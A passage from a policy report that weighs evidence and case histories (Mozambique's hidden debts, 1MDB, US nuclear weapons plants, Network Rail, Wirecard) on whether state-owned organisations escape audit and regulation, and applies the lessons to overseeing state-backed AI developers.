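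Even so, the comparison does not prove that public ownership causes violations. Governments often run services that private companies do not want, and the data may not capture everything that makes those services difficult. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air pollution analysis to every type of large facility, public ones still did worse, but by a margin that could be due to chance. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec had concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's figures do contain several differences, and that those figures broadly agree with their own after allowing for the different methods. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky calls the evidence "pretty good" but warns against drawing simplistic conclusions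 from it.

The records also leave out unreported violations. A 2011 federal audit found that states under-report drinking water violations to the EPA, although it found no systematic pattern. If regulators overlook more violations at public utilities than at private ones, the true gap is larger than the table shows.

The monitoring violations are the most relevant to AI. Konisky and Teodoro consider them a better sign of how managers behave than the health violations, which depend partly on how clean the local river is. An AI developer legally required to test its models on a schedule and report the results would be in a similar position to these utilities, so the finding is a reason to expect a public developer to miss more deadlines than a private one.

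But the finding provides little evidence about kinds of care that no rule specifies, where Hart and colleagues expected public ownership to have an advantage. A public operator might file its paperwork late and still be more thorough than a private one in ways that inspectors don't measure.

### Penalties after a violation

Konisky and Teodoro tested whether regulators are more lenient with public bodies by comparing only facilities that had broken the rules. Public power plants and hospitals that violated the Clean Air Act were about 20% less likely to be fined than private violators, a gap of five percentage points.

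The other two gaps in enforcement are much weaker evidence. Public violators of the air law were about 1% less likely to receive any punitive measure, which is practically no difference. For water utilities, the gap in formal enforcement was three percentage points, and a gap at least that large would turn up about 18% of the time even if ownership made no difference. Konisky and Teodoro still count the water gap in favour of their theory, because they had data on nearly every large utility and not just a sample. This is not very convincing, because regulators' decisions vary from case to case for many reasons, and even a complete record of them contains a lot of chance.

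The evidence of leniency therefore comes mostly from fines for air pollution. The analysis does not cover the size of the fines and measures the seriousness of each violation only roughly. If private plants tended to commit worse offences, regulators would have been right to fine them more often. Konisky and Teodoro do cite earlier research in which courts imposed lower civil penalties on government-owned violators.

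### Why public bodies might comply less

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by comparing what it costs a manager to obey a rule with what it costs to break it.

Complying with a regulation is harder for a public manager than for a private one. New filters cost both the same, but the head of a city water utility has to persuade politicians to raise water charges, while a private firm can usually pass the cost on to its customers more easily. Public managers also have less to lose by breaking the rule, because they have no shareholders to upset, rarely face competition, and are less likely to be fined.

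Regulators have their own reasons to go easy on public bodies. The residents a regulator is supposed to protect end up paying any fine on their city's water utility. Threatening to close a public body is seldom credible, and Konisky and Teodoro remark that the EPA could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Legislators may also protect a public body. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court and administrative decisions over its Tellico Dam, it obtained an exemption from environmental law through legislation.

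The data fit this explanation, but they do not test its parts separately. A utility that cannot afford filters and one whose manager does not fear the regulator would produce the same violations. The distinction matters because the first needs a bigger budget and the second a tougher regulator.

Lack of money is probably the lesser problem for a state-owned AI developer, since a government that wants a national champion is likely to fund it. The reasons for leniency toward public operators seem to apply more strongly, because a ministry's laboratory would have powerful allies and nobody would believe a threat to shut it down.

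Most of the public bodies in these data, however, belonged to cities and counties, while the regulators worked for the state or federal government. A regulator of a national AI laboratory would belong to the same government as the laboratory and might answer to the same minister. The federal government owned only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities in Konisky and Teodoro's data. When they looked at each level of government separately, the results on enforcement were mixed. The US nuclear weapons plants, which one federal department both owned and oversaw, are a closer parallel to a national AI laboratory.

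### Profit and safety at nuclear reactors

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices based on their costs, so the utilities earned little extra by running a reactor well. The buyers sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

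Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. This method removes the effect of anything that happened to all reactors at once, such as a nationwide change in inspections. She found that safety had, if anything, improved at the reactors with new owners. They had fewer of the unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less worker exposure to radiation. They also produced more electricity.

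Her estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, and later work has weakened the result. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) re-examined the unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. The safest reading is that selling the reactors did not make them noticeably more dangerous.

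The result for the sold reactors is evidence about profit, not state ownership. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019), which confirms that the sold reactors produced more power, describes the sellers as investor-owned utilities. Most of the reactors therefore passed from one private company to another, so the result does not prove that private operators are safer than public ones.

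Hausman's study is still useful for judging the case for public ownership, which assumes that an owner who keeps the savings will cut corners. Hausman suggests that the new owners didn't cut corners because accidents would have cost them too much. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so each day of operation brings in a large profit, and a safety problem can shut it down for months.

AI developers do not automatically face the same incentive. A model that helps a criminal write malware keeps earning money from its other users while the victim bears the loss. The incentive would exist if a regulator could suspend the model. Suppose a model earns €10 million a day and the regulator can withdraw it for 30 days after a serious incident. A private developer could then lose up to €300 million, which would give it reason to spend heavily on testing. A state laboratory whose budget does not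 depend on sales would lose only its reputation. The threat of suspension would have more effect on a state-owned company that depended on its own revenue.

Hausman's caveats matter for AI too. She stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because there are no future profits to protect. A private AI developer running out of cash could be tempted to skip safety work in the same way, and a state-owned developer with secure funding might well be safer in that case. Hausman also cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe from her data, so she has to assume that reactors with fewer small problems are less likely to have a very large one. It is uncertain whether anything similar holds for AI models.

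### Which auditors state companies choose

An outside audit is less useful if the company can pick an auditor who will not challenge it. Wang, Wong and Xia (2008), in *State ownership, the institutional environment, and auditor choice*, studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges. They found that companies controlled by provincial, city or county governments were more likely than non-state companies to hire a small auditor from their own region.

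The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Annual Report 2005–06* gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 1993 to 2003. That version counted an auditor as small if it was outside the national top ten by its clients' total assets, and as local if it was from the same province or equivalent region as the client. In 2003, 62% of the 479 companies under local government control used a small local auditor, compared with 45% of the 211 companies that no government controlled. These are raw percentages, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the 17-point gap.

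According to the researchers, companies with political connections could get bank loans and permission to list their shares more easily, so they had less need of a respected auditor to vouch for them. The researchers also say that small local auditors questioned their clients' accounts less often, and that local governments tried to influence these auditors to approve accounts that would help a company sell shares. There may also be a more innocent reason, since a local auditor is likely to know the company and its region better.

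Chan, Lin and Wong (2010), in *The impact of government ownership and institutions on the reporting behavior*, found that in regions with weak institutions, local auditors were more likely than outside ones to approve without reservation the accounts of companies controlled by local governments. This supports the suspicion that the choice of auditor affected the opinion, though companies with cleaner accounts might also have preferred local auditors.

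Companies under central government control favoured small local auditors only in regions with less developed institutions. Where governments interfered less in the economy, or where credit markets or courts worked better, companies under local government control chose high-quality auditors about as often as non-state companies did. Some of the largest state firms have used foreign-linked auditors. According to The China Project's *The Big Four auditors may lose state-owned business in China* (2023), the four biggest international accounting networks audited 24 of the 98 companies under central government control in 2021.

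These studies suggest that somebody other than an AI developer or its owner should choose the developer's auditor. A small testing firm that depends on government contracts could be reluctant to embarrass a laboratory that the government owns, even if it met Illinois's requirement that safety auditors have no financial interest in the developer. Few firms have the expertise to audit a frontier model, so many of them may depend on governments for work. The studies cover financial audits in one country about twenty years ago, so they cannot show how common this problem would be with safety audits.

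### What insiders report about corruption

Official records and audit opinions miss misconduct that stays inside a company, so the OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises and Corruption* (2018) drew on a confidential online survey of company insiders. In 2017, 347 people from 213 state-owned companies in 34 countries answered questions about corruption and other irregular practices. They were board members, senior executives, and heads of legal, audit, compliance and risk departments.

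Of these respondents, 42% said that at least one such practice had occurred in their company in the previous three years. In 49% of the companies, at least one respondent reported this. The figures cover 24 risks, ranging from bribery and fraud to favouritism, undeclared conflicts of interest and breaches of data protection rules, so they do not measure bribery alone.

Respondents rated data protection breaches as the most likely of all these risks, which is relevant to AI developers because they hold records of their users' conversations. More respondents rated the risk of their company receiving bribes as medium or high (32%) than the risk of it offering them (15%). This helps reconcile the survey with Billon and Gillanders's finding that firms with more state ownership make smaller informal payments, since a state firm that pays few bribes may still have employees who take them.

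Among respondents who had witnessed misconduct and said who was involved, 69% named ordinary employees, 42% middle managers, 25% senior executives, 16% board members and 14% a public official. Executives were less likely to report any misconduct (36%) than the heads of audit, compliance and legal departments (45%). The OECD suggests that executives may know less about misconduct or be less willing to admit it. But with 347 people divided among four groups, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

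The survey has no comparison group of private companies, so it cannot show that state ownership increases corruption. The OECD mentions another survey, of private, state and non-profit organisations, in which 33% of respondents had observed misconduct. It acknowledges that the two results are not directly comparable, but still asks why state firms seem more susceptible. The figures do not establish that they are, because the surveys had different respondents and questions. The OECD's explanation is that some state firms have a "too public to fail" mentality, since they do not face the same threat of bankruptcy or takeover as private ones. This fits the theory of the soft budget constraint, but the survey did not test it.

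Participation in the survey was voluntary, and the OECD missed its target of ten companies from each member country. The sample was also uneven, with 27 respondents from Finland and one from Israel. Companies that had been through a scandal may have been more willing to take part, but so may companies that were proud of their record, so it is hard to tell whether the 42% is too high or too low. Because the survey relied on self-reporting, respondents may also have concealed crimes, even though it was anonymous.

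This may matter most at state-owned companies with both commercial and public policy goals. Their staff reported less misconduct than staff at purely commercial state firms, but more pressure to break rules and more difficulties caused by closeness to politicians. The OECD suspects that these staff under-reported the misconduct they had seen. A state-owned AI developer would probably have both kinds of goals, since governments want such companies to serve national strategy as well as earn money. A regulator should therefore be wary of relying on what its managers choose to disclose.

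The OECD has since published anti-corruption guidelines for state-owned firms, which OECD (2025) describes as a response to growing evidence about such firms. National anti-corruption strategies often cover private companies but rarely mention state-owned ones, according to the *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026). A government that owns an AI developer may therefore have no plan for preventing corruption in it.

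### Why AI has no comparable record

Konisky and Teodoro could detect small differences because they had a very large number of cases. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a yearly violation rate of 12% from one of 11% takes roughly 16,000 yearly records for each type of owner. If the world had ten state-owned and ten private frontier developers, collecting that many would take 1,600 years. Distinguishing 40% from 20% would take about 80 records for each type, or eight years, and somewhat longer in practice because a developer that breaks the rules one year is likely to do so again the next.

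Violations are harder to compare among AI developers than among water utilities. Drinking water law sets a limit for each contaminant, and any competent laboratory can check whether a sample exceeds it, but there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give to someone writing malware. The Illinois law requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. A developer that promised a lot could therefore break its framework more often than one that promised almost nothing, and a count of violations would make the more careful developer look worse.

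Researchers could instead follow individual developers before and after a government buys a controlling stake, as Hausman followed reactors through their sale. They would have to account for the timing of the purchase, because a government may buy in just when a developer is in trouble or has made a breakthrough, and either could change the developer's safety record regardless of who owned it.

Each of these methods needs the same information about public and private developers. The incident reports that Illinois and California now require could eventually provide some of it, but the Illinois law excludes government laboratories and California's probably does too. If a ministry's laboratory never has to file a report, researchers will not be able to tell whether it had no incidents or did not report them.

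## What happened when state companies escaped audit and regulation

Case histories can follow a single failure from its start to the day somebody outside finds out, which statistics on broken rules at power plants and water utilities cannot do. This section covers three companies in Mozambique, a Malaysian investment fund, the US nuclear weapons plants, Indonesia's state companies and the operator of Britain's railway tracks. In each case, some ordinary control did not reach an organisation that the state owned or backed. The cases show who was supposed to make up for the missing control, and why they often did not.

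### Mozambique's hidden debts

In 2013 and 2014 three new companies in Mozambique borrowed about $2 billion from foreign banks, and the state guaranteed the loans. The contracts came to more than 12% of the country's annual output, according to Mr Justice Knowles's judgment in the London High Court. A senior officer of the state security service, SISE, chaired all three companies.

Sweden's embassy later hired the investigation firm Kroll to find out what had happened to the money. Kroll's *Independent audit related to loans contracted by ProIndicus S.A., EMATUM S.A* (2017) gives these figures:

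| Company | Purpose | Bank that arranged the loan | Loan | Amount that reached the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProIndicus | Guarding the coast | Credit Suisse | $622 million | $547 million |
| EMATUM | Fishing for tuna | Credit Suisse | $850 million | $760 million |
| MAM | Running shipyards | VTB | $535 million | $500 million |

The banks deducted about $200 million in fees from the loans and sent the rest directly to the supplier, the shipbuilding group Privinvest, so none of the money passed through the companies' own accounts. The companies' plans forecast combined revenue of $2.3 billion by the end of 2016, but by then they had earned almost nothing.

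According to U4's *Over 1 billion US$ in hidden debt*, Mozambique's constitution required the government to submit the guarantees to parliament, but the government did not. The Administrative Court, the country's supreme audit institution, had no part in approving them either.

The companies' legal form helped them avoid scrutiny. The state owned them indirectly, but their founders had set them up as private companies. At the time, separate laws governed state enterprises and companies in which the state held shares (LEX Africa, 2018). An official told Kroll that the finance ministry would have examined the loans more closely if the borrowers had been state enterprises and the ministry had treated the loans as lending to the government.

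That left the finance minister as the main safeguard. Kroll received no document showing that anyone had assessed the risk before the minister signed three of the five guarantees. The minister admitted to Kroll knowingly breaking the budget laws with the guarantees, and said SISE officials had argued for them on national security grounds. The people who asked for the guarantees also warned the officials approving them not to involve anyone else. One official who signed the ministry's opinions on the ProIndicus and MAM guarantees joined EMATUM's board in August 2013, about a month before the minister guaranteed EMATUM's loan. EMATUM paid the official $95,000 over the following year.

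The lenders seem to have known which controls were missing, but they did not make up for them. A finance ministry document suggests that Credit Suisse originally made its lending conditional on approval by the central bank, a check by the Administrative Court and a report to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). According to the documents Kroll saw, the parties "overcame" these conditions, and the bank lent without them.

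The lenders still considered the debt risky even though the state had guaranteed it. Privinvest paid $141 million in what the contracts called contractor fees, and the banks passed most of this on to the investors who bought the debt. For instance, a Mozambican bank paid $18.2 million for a $20 million share of the ProIndicus loan. The fees made up for an interest rate that was too low for a borrower as risky as Mozambique. Anyone who looked only at the interest rate would therefore have underestimated how risky investors thought the loan was.

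The companies had a reputable auditor, Ernst & Young (EY). EMATUM's audited accounts for 2014 recorded that Privinvest, its supplier, had advanced $53 million for interest payments. A letter from Privinvest and a signed statement from EMATUM's side both supported this. But Kroll traced interest payments of more than $51 million to a bank account that did not appear in EMATUM's books. SISE had transferred the money there from a central bank account opened at the finance ministry's request. If Kroll is right, the state was already paying EMATUM's debts while the company's accounts credited Privinvest.

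Outsiders learned about the EMATUM loan early in 2014, but the other two loans stayed secret for another two years. *Costs and Consequences of the Hidden Debt Scandal of Mozambique* (Cortez, Orre and colleagues, 2021) describes how ministers denied to the IMF and foreign ambassadors that any hidden loans existed. The Wall Street Journal exposed the two loans in April 2016. The IMF then suspended its programme, and aid to the government fell by $831 million in a year.

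Kroll worked under the direction of Mozambique's public prosecutor, but it relied on people handing over documents voluntarily. When it asked the companies' management what they had bought, it was told that the information was "classified". It heard three incompatible accounts of $500 million of the spending:

- The finance ministry said that the national budget had absorbed the sum, and an IMF document linked this to maritime security equipment. The ministry could not give details of the equipment.
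- A senior figure at the companies said that it had paid for military equipment and produced an unsigned letter as proof. The official who was supposed to have written the letter refused to sign it.
- Privinvest said that it had delivered no weapons.

Kroll learned more from outsiders. It obtained loan agreements from the banks, contracts from Privinvest and account statements through the central bank. An independent expert then estimated that boats and aircraft invoiced at $1.22 billion should have cost about $505 million. Privinvest had charged $7.9 million each for six light surveillance aircraft. The expert estimated that each should have cost $735,000, or about $1.8 million with a generous allowance for delivering it ready to use. Kroll cautioned that documents it had not seen might explain some of the difference.

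An investigator could use the same method on a secretive state AI laboratory. A cloud company would know how much computing the laboratory had rented, and a chip maker would know how much the laboratory had paid for chips. But if the laboratory tests a model for dangerous abilities entirely on its own premises, nobody outside will have a copy of the results.

Cortez and colleagues estimate that the scandal cost Mozambique $10.7 billion in lost output between 2016 and 2019, on top of $674 million in payments on the loans, and pushed at least 1.9 million people into poverty. The estimate of lost output can only be rough, because commodity prices fell and a drought struck in the same period. If it is roughly right, the boats were a small part of the cost, and most of it came from how lenders and donors reacted when they discovered that the government had lied to them.

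Mozambique's case was heard in London because English law governed the guarantees. 3VB's *Republic of Mozambique secures judgment for over US$2 billion*, by a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the High Court found in July 2024 that bribes had gone to the former finance minister Manuel Chang. The court held Privinvest liable for about $825 million, plus future losses of an estimated $1.5 billion. Mozambique was still trying to recover the money in October 2026, when the Court of Appeal ruled that it could pursue the widow of Privinvest's founder, according to The National's *Lebanese widow can be pursued for husband's role in $2bn corruption scandal* (2026). allAfrica's *Mozambique*, a news report on the public debt, notes that the government still pays interest on the bonds that replaced EMATUM's, although Mozambique's constitutional court declared the scheme illegal.

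The government has rebuilt some controls. The IMF's *Republic of Mozambique Diagnostic Report on Transparency, Governance and Corruption* (2019), which the government wrote with the IMF's help, lists a 2017 decree on debt and guarantees, a new law on state companies and a unit that monitors risks to the budget. When the national gas company later needed a guarantee, the government submitted it to parliament. According to Club of Mozambique, the new law covers both kinds of state company, which closes the gap the three companies had used.

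It is less certain that officials will obey the new rules. State companies already needed the finance ministry's permission to borrow and had ignored this requirement before, according to Economist Intelligence Unit analysts in a report covered by Club of Mozambique. Sever and Bila (2024), in *Republic of Mozambique Selected Issues*, found that the holding agency for state companies now publishes their combined accounts, but the 2020 accounts came out only in 2023. State companies can still buy without a tender whenever an open one is "not possible", a condition the law does not define.

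### How 1MDB kept changing auditors

Najib Razak helped set up the Malaysian state fund 1MDB in 2009, soon after he became prime minister, and chaired its advisory board until 2016. Investigators say at least $4.5 billion went missing, according to Dawn's *Former Malaysian PM Najib Razak convicted in 1MDB graft trial*.

Unlike a state body that the law exempts from audit, 1MDB always had a private auditor. It hired three of the world's four largest accounting firms in turn. The Edge Financial Daily (2018) gives the sequence, largely from the Malaysian Auditor-General's report:

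| Auditor | What it did | How it left |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Would not sign the 2009–10 accounts without documents on a $1 billion joint venture | 1MDB dismissed it in September 2010 |
| KPMG | Signed the accounts for 2009–10 and the next two years, then wanted proof of what an offshore investment was worth | 1MDB dismissed it in December 2013 |
| Deloitte | Signed the accounts for 2012–13 and 2013–14 | It resigned in 2016 |

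1MDB then hired a much smaller firm, Parker Randall. Each of the first two auditors lost the job after asking for evidence that a competent auditor should want, and each time another firm agreed to sign the accounts. Shareholders in an ordinary company might have asked why the auditor had gone, but 1MDB's shareholder was the finance ministry, and Najib was both finance minister and prime minister.

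The public auditor could have made up for this. The Auditor-General examined 1MDB and found that managers had given the board incomplete or wrong information before important decisions, and had made some decisions without its approval. The Sun's *1MDB Audit Report declassified, several discrepancies revealed* adds that 1MDB withheld key documents from the Auditor-General too, including statements from foreign banks. The private firms had faced the same problem, but 1MDB could not dismiss the Auditor-General for reporting it.

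The audit report on 1MDB became an official secret in January 2016 and went to parliament's Public Accounts Committee that March, according to The Edge Markets' *1MDB audit report now declassified, says Auditor-General* (2018). Committee members could study it but not release the details (Free Malaysia Today, *1MDB audit report no longer an official secret*, 2018). Ambrin Buang, the Auditor-General at the time, said he had classified it himself. Malaysiakini's *Auditor-general says he classified final audit report on 1MDB under OSA* reports that Najib had given him the authority to do so in 2012.

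The secrecy also kept the findings from other auditors. Malaysia's voters removed Najib's coalition in May 2018, and the new government declassified the report within a week. On 8 June KPMG told 1MDB that nobody should rely on the three years of accounts it had signed, because the report and other papers contained information that would have changed those accounts. Deloitte had already disowned its two audits in July 2016, when the US Department of Justice published a complaint about the missing money. After KPMG's withdrawal, none of the audited accounts for the five years to March 2014 could be trusted.

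A government could classify a safety audit of its AI laboratory in the same way, and it would have a better excuse because the audit might describe how to misuse the model. The next auditor might then not know what the last one had found.

A foreign investigation and a change of government broke the case open, and Malaysia had designed neither as a control. Stolen money tends to cross borders, which gives foreign prosecutors a reason to investigate. The fund's money paid for property, a yacht and a Hollywood film. A state laboratory that skipped its safety tests would leave no such evidence abroad until somebody misused the model.

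The consequences have been severe but slow. Goldman Sachs agreed in 2020 to pay $3.9 billion over its work on 1MDB's bonds. Malaysia's securities regulator fined Deloitte for failing to promptly report irregularities in the 1MDB group, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC reprimands and fines Deloitte*. In December 2025 the High Court convicted Najib of abuse of power and money laundering, sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him RM11.4 billion. The trial took 294 hearing days over more than six years, and his appeal is still at an early stage, according to The Straits Times' *Najib gets 90-day extension to file petition of appeal in 1MDB case*.

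Malaysia has since expanded the Auditor-General's powers. Parliament of Malaysia's *Akta Audit (Pindaan) 2024* (2024) lets the Auditor-General audit any company that is majority-owned by public bodies or has a state guarantee, if a royal order names it, and check later whether the company has fixed the problems. The number of bodies the Auditor-General can audit rose from 925 to 1,856, according to Malay Mail's *Auditor-general now has authority to audit over 1,800 entities, including GLCs* (2024). But the amending Act does not limit anyone's power to classify the resulting report, and in the 1MDB case the failure came after the Auditor-General had gained access and written a critical report.

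### American nuclear weapons plants

The US nuclear weapons plants are the closest of these cases to a national AI laboratory, because the danger came from the work itself rather than from theft. The plants did secret, highly technical work in competition with a rival state. The federal government owned them and contractors ran them. The Department of Energy, which wanted their output, also set and enforced their safety rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, had no authority over them.

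One of these plants was at Fernald, Ohio, where contractors processed uranium for weapons. According to an appeals court ruling on the Ohio Attorney General's website, the 1,050-acre site had no reactor but produced both radioactive and other hazardous waste. In March 1986 Ohio sued the department and its contractors, alleging among other things that they had disposed of the waste improperly. It asked for civil penalties under federal and state pollution laws.

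The Department of Energy replied that a state could not fine the federal government. It lost in two courts and then won in the Supreme Court in April 1992. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Court held that Congress had not given up the government's immunity from civil fines for past violations of the clean water and hazardous waste laws. A court could still order a plant to stop polluting and fine it if it disobeyed.

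The penalties at stake were $250,000, and the later clean-up of Fernald cost about $4.4 billion. A $250,000 fine would not have deterred the department, but a series of fines, each with a public finding of fault, might have drawn attention to the waste while there was less of it.

Congress reversed part of the court's ruling within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992 let states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste laws, but it did not extend this to the Clean Water Act, the other law in Ohio's case. It also gave the department three extra years to deal with waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous.

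Congress had already created an outside body for nuclear safety, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's *Our Mission and History* dates it to September 1988 and attributes it to growing concern about how well the Department of Energy was protecting its workers and the public. A history on the board's website names three pressures behind its creation: major nuclear accidents, above all Chernobyl; the waning of the arms race; and the lifting of secrecy about the plants' risks and pollution. Only the last was about the plants' own conduct. Without Chernobyl and the waning of the arms race, the department might well have gone on regulating itself.

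The board has five expert members and can hold hearings, investigate and see the department's information. The Secretary of Energy must respond publicly to its recommendations but can reject them. Congress chose this arrangement as a compromise between leaving the department alone and subjecting it to a full regulator.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board defended the compromise in a later report to Congress, arguing that a regulator could harm national security, partly through the delays that regulation often brings. The board was hardly neutral about whether it should be replaced, but its argument is serious. A regulator that can stop work at a weapons plant can also stop the production of weapons, and ministers racing to build AI would make the same argument against a regulator that could stop a training run.

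An underground laboratory in Nevada shows the weakness of the compromise. Scientists there set off explosives next to nuclear material, in arrangements designed not to start a chain reaction. People have known since at least 1989 that geological faults run through the tunnels. In 2024 the board wrote to the Secretary that nobody had evaluated whether those faults could move in an earthquake. Its engineers worry that falling equipment could set off an experimental package and release radioactive material. The department answered in December 2024 that it planned to investigate. By April 2026 the board had seen no substantive action, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab*, although the department was expanding the laboratory to run more experiments.

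The board did its job by finding the problem and putting it on the public record, and the department has not disputed the finding. As an adviser, the board can do no more if the department is in no hurry to act.

An advisory board also depends on the department having staff to act on its advice. Cary (2026), in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, reports that the number of federal employees overseeing contractors at Hanford, a former plutonium site where clean-up costs nearly $3 billion a year, fell from 305 to 209 in one year. Officials told Congress's auditors that heavier workloads raised concerns about safety. Defense Daily's *GAO* reports that staff numbers at the agency that runs the weapons programme fell by nearly 12% while its workload was the highest since the Cold War. No law changed in either case, because a government can weaken supervision of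 its own plants just by letting inspectors leave.

An important limit to the comparison with AI is that waste from Fernald reached soil and water outside the fence, which a state official could sample without the department's permission. Ohio also had its own government, whose voters included people living near the plant. A badly tested AI model leaves no such physical trace to sample, and the people it harms may live in another country.

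### Indonesia and Network Rail

The other two governments changed course without a disaster of this kind.

Indonesia loosened the controls on all its state companies in February 2025. Law No. 1 of 2025 created Danantara, a fund that manages the state's shares and answers to the President. The law also barred the Audit Board, the country's supreme audit institution, from examining state companies unless parliament asked. It declared that the companies' directors and commissioners were not "state administrators", and the anti-corruption commission's powers depend partly on whether a suspect is one. The commission announced in May that it would keep investigating directors and commissioners under older laws.

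Parliament was therefore supposed to decide when an audit was needed, but parties that supported the President held most of its seats. Critics challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. In October 2025 parliament amended it again through Law No. 16 of 2025, which deleted the clause about state administrators and restored the Audit Board's authority over state companies. Danantara remained under the President's control.

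The restrictions lasted about eight months, too short a time to tell what harm they did. A corrupt loan from that period might stay hidden for years, as Mozambique's did. The episode does show that a government can reverse an exemption quickly when critics object to the text of a law. Critics in Mozambique had no such text to object to because officials had bypassed parliament.

Network Rail, which owns and runs most of Britain's railway tracks, was officially a private company from 2002, but it had no shareholders. Its members, most of them from the rail industry or the public, did some of the work of shareholders but had no money at stake. Its lenders had little to worry about because the government guaranteed its debts. The public auditor did not audit its accounts, and freedom of information law did not cover it.

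An outside regulator did, however, supervise Network Rail's safety throughout, first the Health and Safety Executive and from April 2006 the rail regulator, and courts could punish the company for failures. After a train derailed at Grayrigg in 2007, killing a passenger, a court fined the company £4 million. An organisation can therefore be exempt from financial controls and still be subject to safety controls, provided that somebody keeps the two separate.

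This arrangement ended because European accounting rules changed, not because of a scandal. Britain's statisticians reclassified Network Rail as part of central government from September 2014, which put more than £30 billion of debt on the public books. The company's chief executive became personally answerable to Parliament for its spending, and the Comptroller and Auditor General became its auditor. In March 2015, the public gained the right to request its documents.

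Network Rail also lost the freedom to borrow more from the markets whenever a project ran over budget, because it now had to borrow from the government within a fixed limit. The estimated cost of electrifying the Great Western line rose from £1.6 billion to £2.8 billion in about a year, and in 2015 ministers paused two other electrification schemes. Reclassification made the overruns harder to absorb quietly, although it did not cause them and the new auditor did not discover them. Economic theory usually associates public ownership with soft budgets, but Network Rail's budget became harder once the government had to count the company's debt as its own.

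### An exempt success and a private failure

A list of mostly failures would make any exemption look dangerous and ordinary controls look better than they are. Two further cases test both impressions.

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme designs and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. It shares a department and a Cold War history with the nuclear weapons plants, but has wider exemptions than they do. The civilian regulator does not license its reactors, and the law that created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board excludes them. Yet the Navy reports that it has not had a reactor accident since its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. This is the Navy's own account, but Congress's auditors inspected the programme's sites and in 1991 judged their environmental and safety practices adequate, at a time when the weapons plants were notorious.

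So secrecy and self-regulation do not always lead to poor safety, but the programme has some unusual advantages. One director is responsible for reactors from design to disposal and serves for eight years, long enough to outlast most politicians who might press for speed. The programme also voluntarily asks the civilian regulator to comment on its designs. Perhaps most important, a submarine's crew lives a few metres from the reactor, and foreign ports would turn the ships away after an accident, so the Navy would be the first to suffer from its own carelessness. An AI laboratory is more like the weapons plants, whose carelessness harmed their neighbours.

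Wirecard, a private-sector German payments company, was subject to nearly every ordinary control. Its shares were in Germany's leading index, banks lent to it, a financial regulator oversaw trading in its shares, and EY approved its accounts for about ten years. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist. For years, EY had relied on documents from a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. Germany's audit watchdog later fined EY and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

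The regulator, BaFin, missed the fraud at Wirecard. When the Financial Times reported on the company's suspicious accounting in 2019, BaFin temporarily banned investors from betting against the shares and even filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. The German state did not own Wirecard, but many people in Berlin were proud of it as a rare German technology success, and that seems to have been enough to make officials see its critics as the problem. A private AI developer that a government regards as a national champion might get the same protection even if the state owns no shares in it.

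Wirecard also makes it harder to blame state ownership for the auditing failures elsewhere. EY's auditors in Germany accepted false evidence from a private client, much as its auditors in Mozambique seem to have done from a state-owned one. But EY's refusal to sign accounts had a much greater effect at Wirecard than at 1MDB. After EY refused to sign Wirecard's accounts on 18 June 2020, banks had the right to call in about €2 billion of loans, and the company filed for insolvency a week later. 1MDB hired KPMG and went on borrowing after EY refused to sign its accounts in 2010.

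## What state-backed AI developers disclose today

Outsiders hold few records of an AI laboratory's safety tests, so the public depends mostly on what the laboratory chooses or has to publish.

Many of the bodies that governments describe as their national AI effort buy shares in companies, run computing centres, coordinate policy or supply data, but do not train models. Such a body can tell the public what it paid and what rights it got in return, but it has no safety test results of its own to publish and may not be entitled to see the developer's.

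### Five public developers

The table compares five state-controlled developers. "Not found" means that no public answer turned up, though one may exist.

| Developer | Legal form | State's share | Auditor | Freedom of information | Bankruptcy | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Company | Majority, through the Public Investment Fund | Not found | Interim rules from 2020 cover public bodies; whether they reach Humain not found | Not found | Not found |
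| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | Research institute under a government council | All | Abu Dhabi's public auditor; published accounts not found | Not found | Not found | Promised in 2024; not found |
| China Telecom's AI unit | Subsidiary of a listed company | About 64% of the parent | The parent's outside auditor, for the whole group | National rules cover government offices, not this company | Ordinary law | Not found |
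| Sber (Russia) | Listed company and bank | 50% plus one share | Outside auditor | The law covers state bodies, not companies | Special procedure for banks | Ethics principles; policy on frontier risks not found |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Model built by public institutions | All | Swiss Federal Audit Office | Covered | Not found | Safety tests, and documents that follow the EU's code of practice |

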